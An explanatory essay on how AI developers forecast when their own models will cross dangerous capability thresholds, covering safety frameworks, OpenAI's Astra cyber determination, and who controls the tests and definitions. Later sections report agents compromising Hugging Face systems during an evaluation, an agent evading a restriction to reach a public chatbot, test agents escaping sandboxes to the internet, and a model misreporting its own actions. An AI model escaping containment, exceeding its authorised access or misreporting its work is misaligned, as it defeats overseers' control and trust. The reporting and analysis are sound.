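# AI developers' forecasts of when their own models will cross dangerous capability thresholds

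## Capability thresholds and who decides that one has been crossed

Companies that build the most advanced AI models publish descriptions of abilities that would make a model dangerous, such as helping a novice produce a biological weapon, breaking into well-defended computer systems unaided, or speeding up AI research itself. Each description is a *capability threshold*, a level of ability at which the company should have stronger safeguards in place. A company sets out its thresholds, tests and safeguards in a *safety framework*. Developers also forecast, with varying precision, when their own models will reach these levels. They see more of the evidence than anyone else, but they also decide what to train, how to test it and when to announce a result, so they can influence whether their forecasts come true.

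Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first framework in September 2023. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) described the principle as if-then commitments, under which the company introduces stricter safeguards if a model exceeds a certain level of capability. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within months of the first framework. By December 2025 twelve developers had frameworks, nine of them with capability thresholds, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. The frameworks most often cover the threats of biological weapons, cyberattack and automated AI research.

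A *crossing* occurs when a model gains the ability in question, whether or not anyone notices. A *determination* is the developer's formal decision about whether a crossing has occurred. The two can be weeks or months apart.

### One threshold, from definition to safeguard

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI went through the whole process of judging a model called Astra against a capability threshold, starting with the threshold's definition. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that, with suitable tools, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real-world systems without human help. The second is that it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a high-level goal.

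No single test measures either ability directly, so OpenAI combined several that come close. On 7 August, after a few days of internal evaluations and expert assessments, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical level in Astra. It made the determination on 1 September, and its *Path to Astra* (2026) presents the evidence. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of building working exploits for known flaws. Because those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI assembled 20 serious, more recently disclosed vulnerabilities in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did far better on these than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts then tested it on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the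 browser, it built a chain of exploits that ran commands on the host computer when the browser opened an HTML file. In the operating system, it started with an ordinary user account and gained full control.

The definition refers to "many" hardened systems, while the expert-led work that OpenAI described covered one browser and one operating system. OpenAI judged that the evidence as a whole showed Astra had crossed the threshold. That seems reasonable, but a company that read "many" strictly could have concluded from the same results that Astra had not yet crossed it.

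If a model crosses the Critical threshold during development, OpenAI's framework requires the company to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. In practice, OpenAI slowed development and stopped only part of it. By 18 August, the date of its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI required automated monitoring whenever anyone ran Astra with tools, and it was holding back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Some of the slowdown had a separate cause, because OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks after its agents compromised the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a cyber evaluation. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August.

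OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more of the harmful cyber requests it receives. In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round a refusal, Astra refused 91.5% of such requests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also planned to limit advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers at first. It then judged that these safeguards reduced the risk enough for release. A Critical rating therefore does not prevent a model's release. On 5 November OpenAI released another model with that rating, GPT-6 Cyber, to a small group of vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

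### The levels at three developers

OpenAI sets two capability levels, High and Critical, in each of three categories. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes a High model as one that could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and a Critical model as one that could open unprecedented new ones. "Severe" means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. For a High model, OpenAI commits to having safeguards in place before release and security controls during development. For a Critical model, it commits to having the full safeguards in place during development too.

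| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or, connected to laboratory equipment, completes the engineering of a biological threat with no human involved |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or automates the finding and exploiting of flaws that matter in practice | Exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems unaided, or devises and executes new attacks from a high-level goal |
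| AI self-improvement | Has the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or yields a new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running |

In the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) added a companion document on how its practices fit new laws in California and the EU, and confirmed that the framework remained the foundation. On 7 August 2026 the company stopped ruling out a Critical level in Astra, and on 18 August it was still promising to "evolve" the framework.

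Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), has changed more. In the first version, each capability level came with a set of required safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL), and Anthropic committed to pause if it couldn't put them in place before a model reached the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI policy research institute GovAI. Anthropic defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and left the higher levels largely open. It rewrote the policy in February 2026, partly because it had come to think that a single company might be unable to build the safeguards for higher levels. It now keeps one list of mitigations it plans to pursue whatever its competitors do, and another that maps capabilities to the mitigations it recommends for the whole industry. Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July 2026, has its notes on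 ASLs in an appendix.

Anthropic still has capability thresholds. Its page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026) lists an April clarification of the threshold for AI research, which is roughly two years of AI progress in one year, and a May revision of the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. But the consequences of crossing a threshold are less automatic than they used to be. The industry-wide map of what should follow is a recommendation, and Anthropic calls the goals in its published safety roadmap nonbinding.

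Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "critical capability levels". A model that reaches one may pose a heightened risk of severe harm without mitigation. According to the definition METR quotes from version 3.0 of the *Frontier Safety Framework*, the company sets a level by identifying the main ways a model could lead to severe harm and the minimum abilities it would need for them. The levels cover misuse, machine-learning research and misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions). Google DeepMind (2025) uses early-warning evaluations, which are meant to raise an alert before a model reaches a critical level, and applies some mitigations before that point too. It added "tracked capability levels" in certain domains with version 3.1 of the framework on 17 April 2026.

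### Who writes, who tests, who decides

All three companies write their own thresholds, run or commission their own tests, and decide for themselves whether a model has crossed a threshold. At OpenAI, staff compile the test results for the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee. The company's leadership appoints its members and chair. OpenAI sets in advance the scores that would indicate a crossing, but the group weighs those scores along with everything else it knows before recommending a course of action. The chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision and can do so without the group. A committee of the board can review that decision, and the board itself can reverse it. OpenAI also decides whether to involve outsiders. It works with third-party testers if it deems that a release warrants deeper testing and if suitable testers are available, and the advisory group "may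 opt" for independent expert opinion.

Anthropic gives outsiders a more formal role. It publishes a risk report every three to six months, and in certain circumstances it must submit the report to external reviewers, who see it with few or no redactions and publish their assessment. In February 2026 Anthropic said that none of its models yet required external review. Anthropic selects the reviewers, and since April 2026 its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which also elects members of the company's board, has had the power to approve the selection and to request a review itself. The reviewers comment on Anthropic's reasoning after the fact, but the company still decides whether a threshold has been crossed.

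*Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, calls the tracked levels an improvement but the new governance section thin. It says the company still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

The problem is probably worst for AI research, where the company holds most of the evidence. A forum post, *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, criticizes OpenAI for certifying itself. According to the post, self-improvement is the only one of the three categories in the GPT-5.5 system card with no external evaluators. The post also rightly notes that OpenAI has not defined a "generational" improvement or how many months count as "several", so two honest assessors could disagree about the same model.

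Lawmakers have mostly let developers set their own thresholds. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish the thresholds they use but does not prescribe any. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice define their own risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached, and estimate when it will reach further tiers. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, complained that the company was making consequential safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards. It proposed shared thresholds based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests.

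### Why developers need forecasts

Developers need to forecast when a model will cross a threshold because the safeguards it would then require can take months to put in place. In October 2024 Anthropic published its plans for ASL-3. They included four layers of protection against misuse, with measures ranging from access controls to rapid responses to new jailbreaks. They also included a long list of security measures, such as requiring several people to authorise access to model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run. Anthropic already had many of the security measures in place but was still building the protections against misuse. It activated ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, seven months after publishing the plans.

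Stronger security takes longer to put in place, and no developer could get the strongest kind on the day a test shows that its model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic cites a report in which RAND, an American research organisation, describes the security needed to stop top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible" and says that achieving it will probably take help from the national security community.

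OpenAI's rules call for some precautions before a model crosses a threshold, so they depend on someone making a forecast. The company starts work on safeguards when a model appears likely to cross a threshold, before any formal determination that it has. It extends the extra precautions for Critical models to models that it forecasts will become Critical. It treats the High level for self-improvement largely as a warning, and by that point it wants to have made significant progress on the safety research and security that the Critical level will require.

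Testing also causes delays, because developers test at intervals and some experiments are slow. Models improve between tests, so Anthropic's first policy included a buffer, a sixfold margin of scale between the model under test and one that might be dangerous. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish that margin. It had relied on observation and rough estimates because its techniques could not give confident predictions of this kind. Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't show that the risk is high. Laboratory trials could in principle settle the question, but they take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish.

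A developer that runs out of lead time loses computing power or working time. In August 2026 OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. Many Astra workloads also stood idle until engineers moved them to more secure environments.

### Where the forecasts appear

Developers make their forecasts in several kinds of documents and on several kinds of occasions. Few forecasts include a probability or a firm date, and some are little more than hints that a threshold is near.

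- Safety frameworks: in April 2025 OpenAI wrote that its systems would "soon" be capable of creating a meaningful risk of severe harm.
- System cards, the test reports that accompany a model: for deep research, a research agent that it released in February 2025, OpenAI reported that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, as METR notes.
- Risk reports: on 10 February 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. It determined that the model had not crossed its AI research threshold, but explained that it was finding this increasingly difficult to rule out.
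- Blog posts: on 18 August 2026 OpenAI wrote of preliminary evidence that Astra, then still unreleased, "may meet" the Critical threshold.
- Testimony: in July 2023 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told a US Senate subcommittee that within two to three years there was a substantial risk of AI systems enabling many more people to carry out large-scale biological attacks.
- Share prospectuses, in which a company describes its business and its risks to investors: Anthropic confidentially submitted a draft registration statement to the US Securities and Exchange Commission in 2026.

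## Forecasts, targets, commitments and precautionary designations

Developers make different kinds of statements about future capabilities, and readers easily confuse them because they often sound alike. Suppose a company is training a new model and has a threshold for helping novices make a biological weapon. It could make any of these four statements.

| Kind of statement | Example | What goes wrong |
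|---|---|---|
| Forecast: how likely an event is by a given date | "There is a 70% chance that one of our models will cross the threshold by the end of 2027." | The belief is mistaken: the events that the company rates at 70% happen much more or less often than that |
| Target: what the company intends to bring about by a given date | "By the end of 2027 we intend to have a model that can design vaccines unaided." | The date passes and the company has no such model |
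| Commitment: a promise to act, usually if something else happens | "If a model crosses the threshold, we will not release it until our safeguards are ready." | The condition holds and the company does not act as it promised |
| Precautionary designation: treating a model as over the threshold because a crossing is possible | "We cannot rule out that this model has crossed the threshold, so we are applying the safeguards now." | The company already had enough evidence to rule a crossing out, or it does not apply the safeguards |

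A single outcome rarely proves a forecast wrong. If a company forecasts a 70% chance that one of its models will cross the threshold by the end of 2027 and none does, it can fairly reply that it gave that result a 30% chance. Only a long run of forecasts can show whether events the company gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Nobody can grade a forecast that has no probability or no date.

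A missed target is a failure of execution and needn't involve a mistaken belief. Managers often set targets they expect to miss because the attempt is useful. A company can't break a conditional commitment before the condition is met, but it can withdraw the commitment, which leaves the people who relied on it in much the same position as if the company had broken it. If a model is given a precautionary designation and later found to be below the threshold, that doesn't show the precaution was a mistake, just as a clear X-ray doesn't show that the doctor was wrong to order it.

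### OpenAI's automated researcher

In a livestream at the end of October 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced two dates for automating its own research. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, presented them as internal goals. The company aimed to have AI research "interns" by September 2026 that would meaningfully speed up its researchers, and a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028 that could carry out larger projects on its own. TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* (2025) reports that Sam Altman, the chief executive, also spoke of a "goal" for March 2028.

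These were targets, but the two men hedged them partly as if they were forecasts. Pachocki warned that the company might be "quite wrong" about the dates, which is how people talk about a prediction. Altman recalled that OpenAI had set goals before and "missed them miserably". MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* (2025) quotes a written summary in which he added that the company might "totally fail". He also called both dates "plausible", which is a forecast, but one so weak that hardly any outcome could count against it.

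The next day, The Information's *How Realistic is OpenAI's 2028 Timeline For Automating AI Research Itself?* (2025) described Pachocki's remarks as a "very specific prediction". A year later, Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026) called the intern an objective and quoted Altman's word "plausible". eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* (2026) cited Engadget's article but described Altman as "predicting" both systems.

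OpenAI's own wording has not helped. Altman and Pachocki (2026), in *Built for broad benefit*, listed the automated researcher among the company's three main goals. They then gave an "internal belief" that by March 2028 AI systems "may" be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research alongside its staff. This is closer to a forecast, and it describes something milder than the fully automated researcher of the livestream. Yet Daily Sabah, a Turkish newspaper, reported that OpenAI was predicting recursive self-improvement by March 2028, meaning AI systems that design and train their successors with little human involvement. (The same article quoted the AI critic Gary Marcus, who dismissed talk of a slowdown at OpenAI and Anthropic as "pre-IPO marketing".)

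A government has reason to prepare for automated research if OpenAI is predicting that it will arrive by 2028, whatever OpenAI itself does. If OpenAI is instead describing what it wants to build, the government might also ask it to build something else, or to build it more slowly. This difference matters more because the target is close to OpenAI's own Critical level for AI self-improvement.

### The research intern

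OpenAI declared the first target met on 6 September 2026. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) bases this claim on "our measurements" and defines a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition sets no success rate and no limit on how much help a person may give.

Both omissions affect the verdict. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge how its agents had done on researchers' tasks, counting only those whose outcome it could establish. On tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, humans had intervened at least once in more than half of the successes over the previous six months. OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* post (2026), published on 18 November, estimated that in October agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks and 35% of four-to-eight-hour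 tasks entirely on their own, up from 23% and 13% in March. They managed 79% of the work of monitoring training runs but only 25% of the work of writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

None of this shows that OpenAI missed its target, because the definition allows for direction and human interns need help too. But if OpenAI had required agents to finish most tasks of that length unaided, it would have had to report a miss. The company set the target, wrote the definition, took the measurements and announced the result. Its evidence best supports a more modest claim, that agents had become useful to its researchers. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of agent computing a day at OpenAI's list prices.

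We also can't learn much about OpenAI's forecasting skill from success here, because the company had called the September date plausible without saying whether that meant a 30% or a 90% chance.

### Anthropic's precaution in May 2025

Anthropic's activation of its ASL-3 safeguards with the release of Claude Opus 4 combined several kinds of statement. The relevant threshold was the ability to significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An earlier model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was far enough below this threshold to be released under the ordinary ASL-2 safeguards. But it had improved on some tasks that stand in for steps in making a biological weapon, and Anthropic made a loose forecast that future models would soon approach or cross the threshold.

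Anthropic then decided to put the stronger safeguards on its next most advanced model even if it had not yet found them necessary. It wanted them ready before it needed them, and it expected to learn from running them. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor on some of the weapons-related tasks. Some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Anthropic did not determine that the model had crossed the threshold, but it did determine that the model did not need the stricter ASL-4 safeguards. It left open a return to ASL-2 if further work showed that the old safeguards were enough.

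The precaution was sensible, but it left outsiders unable to tell whether the earlier forecast was right. Anthropic had expected one of its models to cross the threshold soon, and it then acted as though one had, without establishing whether it had.

Precautions can also make it harder to tell whether a company has kept its word. *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a forum post, accused the company of changing an earlier commitment. A commenter pointed out that Anthropic was only treating the model as ASL-3, and asked whether it had therefore technically avoided breaking the commitment. If a promise takes effect only once the company determines that a model has crossed a threshold, the company can delay it by applying safeguards without deciding whether the model has crossed the threshold.

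### Astra, from "cannot rule out" to Critical

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. This gave almost no information as a forecast, because it would have been true whether the chance was 5% or 95%. OpenAI nevertheless paused many Astra workloads as a precaution, and it settled the question in less than four weeks.

Eleven days later OpenAI wrote that it had "determined" that Astra "may" have a critical level of capability, meaning only that it had not ruled this out. OpenAI made the formal determination on 1 September.

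Whether OpenAI kept its commitment can depend on which of these dates counts. The framework requires a halt while OpenAI specifies safeguards, and the company restarted its largest training run on 28 August, four days before the determination. If the commitment took effect on 1 September, there was nothing left to halt. If it took effect on 7 August, the largest run stayed paused for three weeks, but smaller-scale work on Astra continued under stricter controls. OpenAI has a defence either way, because it put new security requirements in place before the restart. A commitment would be less open to dispute if it named the event that triggers it.

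OpenAI soon began selling models it rated Critical as ordinary products. By late October it had released GPT-6.1 Terra, which it also rated Critical for cybersecurity and which kept the protections built for Astra, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026). Terra was available to all ChatGPT Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu users, and to developers at half GPT-5.6 Terra's price per token. OpenAI gave copying invoices into accounting software as an example of its use.

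### Whether an agent can predict its own choices

A developer decides what to train, so its forecast of when its models will cross a dangerous capability threshold is partly a forecast of its own decisions. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone can forecast their own decisions while still making them.

In *Intention* (1957), the philosopher G. E. M. Anscombe compared the sentences "I am going to be sick" and "I am going to take a walk". They have the same grammar, but the first is normally a prediction, which the speaker would support with evidence, and the second expresses an intention, supported by reasons for walking. She also imagined a man shopping from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the man's purchases don't match his list, the mistake is in what he did, whereas if they don't match the detective's notes, the mistake is in the notes. A target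 is like the shopping list, and a forecast is like the detective's notes, except that the forecaster writes it in advance.

Anscombe thought that a person could intend to do something while predicting that they would fail. A man hanging from a precipice by his fingers may be certain that he will fall and still be determined not to let go. Similarly, OpenAI could aim for an automated researcher by March 2028 while believing that it had only a 20% chance of succeeding.

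Isaac Levi, an American philosopher, argued in *The Covenant of Reason* (1997) that deliberation crowds out prediction, meaning that people cannot coherently assign probabilities to which option they will choose while they are still choosing. In one of his arguments, a person is certain of choosing the best option and so must give every other option a probability of zero. But an option with no chance of being chosen isn't really available, so the person has nothing left to choose between.

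Another argument, which Levi shared with the German philosopher Wolfgang Spohn, concerns bets. A common way to measure how strongly people believe something is to ask what odds they would accept on it. Suppose a chief executive thinks that starting a training run is worth $3 million more to the company than waiting, and she is offered a ticket that costs $1 million and pays $5 million if she waits. Buying the ticket and waiting would gain her $4 million, so she buys it and waits. If the bet were a tenth of the size at the same odds, she would gain only $400,000 that way, so she would turn it down and start the run. Her answer depends on the size of the bet, but a degree of belief should depend only on the odds. Levi concluded that she has no measurable degree of belief that she will wait.

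The decision theorist James Joyce replied in *Levi on Causal Decision Theory and the Possibility of Predicting One's Own Actions* (2002) that this argument relies on a flawed way of measuring belief. The bet changes the choice it is supposed to measure, but the chief executive may still have had a belief before anyone offered the bet. Joyce also argued that people need beliefs about their own decisions to act on those decisions, and that such beliefs tend to be self-fulfilling because believing that one will do something is part of settling on it. In *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002), Wlodek Rabinowicz examined the betting argument separately and also concluded that deliberation need not exclude self-prediction.

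Joyce seems to be right that such beliefs exist. The case is even clearer for a company than for a person, because a company's forecasting staff can estimate what its leaders will decide much as an outsider would. But Joyce's account also gives outsiders a reason for caution. If a chief executive puts the chance that her company will continue training at 90%, the number mostly reflects her current intention, which she can change the next day.

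Both sides accept probabilities for what would follow from each option, and nobody could deliberate sensibly without them. Levi objected to probabilities for the choice itself.

### Delphic and Odyssean guidance

Central banks have a similar problem when they talk about future interest rates, which they set themselves. *Macroeconomic Effects of Federal Reserve Forward Guidance* (Campbell, Evans, Fisher and colleagues, 2012) divides such statements into two kinds. In "Delphic" guidance, named after the Greek oracle, the bank forecasts the economy and its own probable response. In "Odyssean" guidance, the bank promises a future action and so binds itself, as Odysseus did when he had his crew tie him to the mast.

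The same words can have opposite effects depending on whether the public takes them as a forecast or a commitment. In August 2011 the US Federal Reserve said that economic conditions would probably warrant exceptionally low interest rates at least until mid-2013. Businesses had a reason to put off investing if they took this as a forecast of a weak economy, but a reason to invest sooner if they took it as a promise to keep borrowing cheap even if the economy recovered. Campbell and his colleagues found signs that people often took such statements as forecasts. When the Federal Reserve signalled higher future rates than markets had expected, private forecasters tended to lower their predictions of unemployment, apparently because they took the signal as good news about the economy, although higher rates by themselves should raise unemployment.

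A developer's if-then commitment is Odyssean, meaning that it binds the company's future actions, at least while the company cannot easily rewrite it. OpenAI's March 2028 target does not fit well as either a forecast or a commitment, because the company has no settled expectation that it will succeed and has not bound itself to try. In the post declaring that it had met its intern target, OpenAI said it would slow or stop development if it found that proceeding posed an unacceptable safety risk. Such a target shows outsiders what the company is working towards but leaves it free to change its plans.

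### Conditional forecasts

A developer can separate its beliefs about the technology from its plans by giving a conditional forecast, which states how likely a crossing is if the company makes certain choices. Outsiders can then add their own view of what the company will do. Suppose a developer puts the chance of a crossing within a year at 60% if it keeps training as planned and at 10% if it pauses. An outsider who thinks there is a 70% chance that it will keep training can combine these:

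0.6 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.45

The overall chance is 45%. The developer has supplied the numbers it is best placed to know, without having to predict its own decision.

The conditions attached to a forecast need careful wording. When OpenAI restricted work on Astra in August 2026, the number of chips it gave to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in a week. Its researchers moved to other models, and this shift made up for about 85% of the drop. The condition "if we pause work on Astra" could therefore be met while the company was training almost as much as before.

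The condition should also not depend on the test results. If a developer pauses training whenever a model looks dangerous, its forecasts for the case where training continues would be graded mainly when a crossing was unlikely. They would then look too pessimistic even if they had been reasonable. A condition based on a choice the company makes in advance, such as its budget for computing power, reduces this problem.

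Altman and Pachocki's "internal belief" about March 2028 could be restated in conditional form as follows. The probabilities and the test are invented, because the original statement had neither.

> If OpenAI uses the computing power it now plans to use for research, and pauses frontier training for no more than three months in total, there is a 40% chance that by 31 March 2028 one of its models will complete at least half of a set of month-long AI research projects without human help. With half that computing power, the chance is 20%. Outside assessors will choose the projects and judge the results. OpenAI intends to use the full amount. It will stop training any model it cannot secure to its published standard.

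The first two sentences are forecasts, and someone who doubts OpenAI's plans can still use them. The last two sentences give an intention and a commitment, which readers can check against what the company later does. If OpenAI pauses for longer than three months, the forecasts lapse and nobody can grade them. Such a pause could easily happen. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that by November 2026 the company had already paused some training and held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

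## How a developer controls the outcome it forecasts

A developer has three kinds of control over whether its forecast comes true. It has *causal control* over whether and when a model crosses the threshold because it decides how much computing power to use, which models to train, when to pause and what to release. It has *control of evidence* because it decides when to test a model, how much effort to put into elicitation (the prompting, tooling and tuning used to bring out a model's full capabilities in a test) and whether to count models that only its own staff use. It has *control of definition* because it writes the threshold and chooses who may declare that a model has crossed it.

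Causal control changes what a developer's models can do. For example, pausing training delays the danger. Control of evidence affects whether anyone learns that a model has crossed a threshold, but it doesn't change the model. Postponing a test, for example, delays only the discovery of a crossing. Control of definition changes what counts as a crossing.

### An invented example

Suppose a journalist asks a company how likely its next model is to cross a threshold by the end of the year. Four steps have to happen before the company declares that the model has crossed it. The numbers here are invented, and each is the chance that a step happens if all the steps above it have happened.

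| Step | Chance |
|---|---|
| The company trains the model by the deadline | 0.9 |
| The model has the ability that the threshold describes | 0.7 |
| The company tests it adequately by the deadline | 0.8 |
| The company declares a crossing on the evidence | 0.75 |

The chance that the ability exists by the deadline is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. The chance that the company declares a crossing is 0.63 × 0.8 × 0.75, or about 0.38. The company could honestly give the journalist either number, depending on whether "cross" means that a model has the ability or that the company has declared it.

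Suppose the company tests later, so that the chance of adequate testing by the deadline falls from 0.8 to 0.5. The chance of a declared crossing falls to 0.24, but the chance that the ability exists stays at 0.63. The company could also lower the chance of a declaration by delaying training or by making the threshold harder to meet.

| What the company does | Chance that a model meets the threshold | Chance of a declared crossing |
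|---|---|---|
| Keeps to its plan | 0.63 | 0.38 |
| Tests later (0.8 becomes 0.5) | 0.63 | 0.24 |
| Delays training (0.9 becomes 0.45) | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| Rewrites the threshold (0.7 becomes 0.4) | 0.36 | 0.22 |

The last three rows would look nearly the same to someone who sees only the announcements, but only delaying training makes a dangerous model less likely. When the company rewrites the threshold, the model is as capable as under the original plan, but fewer of its possible abilities count as a crossing.

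If the deadline passes without a declaration, an outsider can conclude little about whether the ability exists. The chance that it does is 41% under the original plan and 52% if the company tests late.

The example assumes the company never declares a crossing by mistake, and it leaves out precautionary designations. A company can apply safeguards without declaring a crossing, as Anthropic did in May 2025, so a low chance of a declaration doesn't necessarily mean weak protection.

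### Pauses and a shelved release

OpenAI paused training twice in the summer and autumn of 2026. In August it reported a two-week halt in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. It wanted time to strengthen its research environments, test them against attacks and extend its monitoring, which had not covered all training runs in which models used tools.

OpenAI gave somewhat different accounts of why it had acted. Its announcement named the Hugging Face incident as one of two developments behind the changes, but it told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Altman gave a more general explanation in a post quoted in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), writing that the company had always said it would act if capabilities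 outstripped safety work. The reason matters to a forecaster because a company that pauses to fix one fault will probably resume once it has fixed it, while a company that pauses whenever safety work falls behind will probably pause again.

eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* called the pause "narrower than the word implies". That seems fair, since OpenAI carried on with smaller-scale training and evaluations. At about the same time, Anthropic reached a different conclusion about its own models. On 14 August it said that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, as Axios noted. Someone who forecast both companies' progress only from technical trends would have missed this difference, which came from their leaders' judgement.

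The second pause followed an incident on 20 September. An agent that was supposed to work offline got round a restriction during training and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. OpenAI then stopped training its most capable models, evaluating them and running them with tools. It had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments, and they found previously unknown flaws that let them escape and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed these flaws and resumed training on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

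This pause affected two steps of the invented example. OpenAI was not training its most capable models, so they were less likely to gain a new ability. It was also not evaluating them, so it was less likely to discover an ability they already had. OpenAI did not announce the restart until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). For three weeks, outsiders who relied on its announcements could have assumed that training was still paused.

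The two halts lasted 25 days in total, and OpenAI held back its largest run for longer. A delay of a few weeks makes little difference to a forecast for the end of 2028, but it can determine whether a forecast for the end of the month comes true. A developer's control over the outcome therefore matters most when a model is close to crossing a threshold, which is also when governments and customers most want a reliable forecast.

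OpenAI also controls what it releases. On 28 September it confirmed that it had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised tasks and telling users what it had done (quoted in Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In some tests the model had misreported its own actions. According to Mint, OpenAI had made the model less likely to give up on hard tasks, and had to weigh this persistence against the risk that it would take unauthorised actions. GPT-6.1 Astra was not the model involved in the 20 September incident.

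OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra changed the outcome of any forecast about released models, but it could not undo any threshold crossing, because the model already existed and kept whatever abilities it had. A question such as "Will OpenAI release a more capable Astra model by 31 October?" would have resolved as "no" because the company judged that the model behaved badly, even though it was ready to test. OpenAI released its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) noted that this was days before Anthropic's shares were due to start trading.

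Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credited OpenAI for scrapping GPT-6.1 Astra and saw it as a sign that the company takes its duty to limit harm seriously. But he objected to a private company deciding whether the public gets a potentially dangerous product. His objection would hold even if OpenAI always chose well. It also applies to forecasts, because OpenAI alone set the standard that the model failed to meet.

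### Tests, and the models that count

A developer can affect the evidence through ordinary decisions about schedules and methods, without hiding anything. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under its Responsible Scaling Policy and reported several lapses. It had finished its latest evaluations three days after the three-month limit because its teams were still improving their elicitation. Some of its tests had also lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step, or letting it try a task several times and keeping the best attempt. Anthropic saw little risk that the tests had substantially understated the model's abilities. It then lengthened the interval between evaluations to six months so that its teams would not have to rush.

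Anthropic had a good reason for the longer interval, since a careful test twice a year may well find more than a hurried one every quarter. But a model could gain an ability just after one round of tests and have it for almost six months before the next, unless something else prompted the company to check. Anthropic disclosed all of this itself, and outsiders would otherwise have had little way to know that the tests had left out such basic techniques.

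A developer also chooses which version of a model to test, and this can affect whether the model appears to cross a threshold. OpenAI based its published cybersecurity results for Astra on the version available through Daybreak Blue, its access programme for defensive security work, rather than the default product. The default version refuses more cyber requests and might have looked much weaker in the same tests, so OpenAI's choice made a crossing easier to find. The choice was right because a capability threshold concerns what a model can do, including tasks it would refuse for an ordinary customer.

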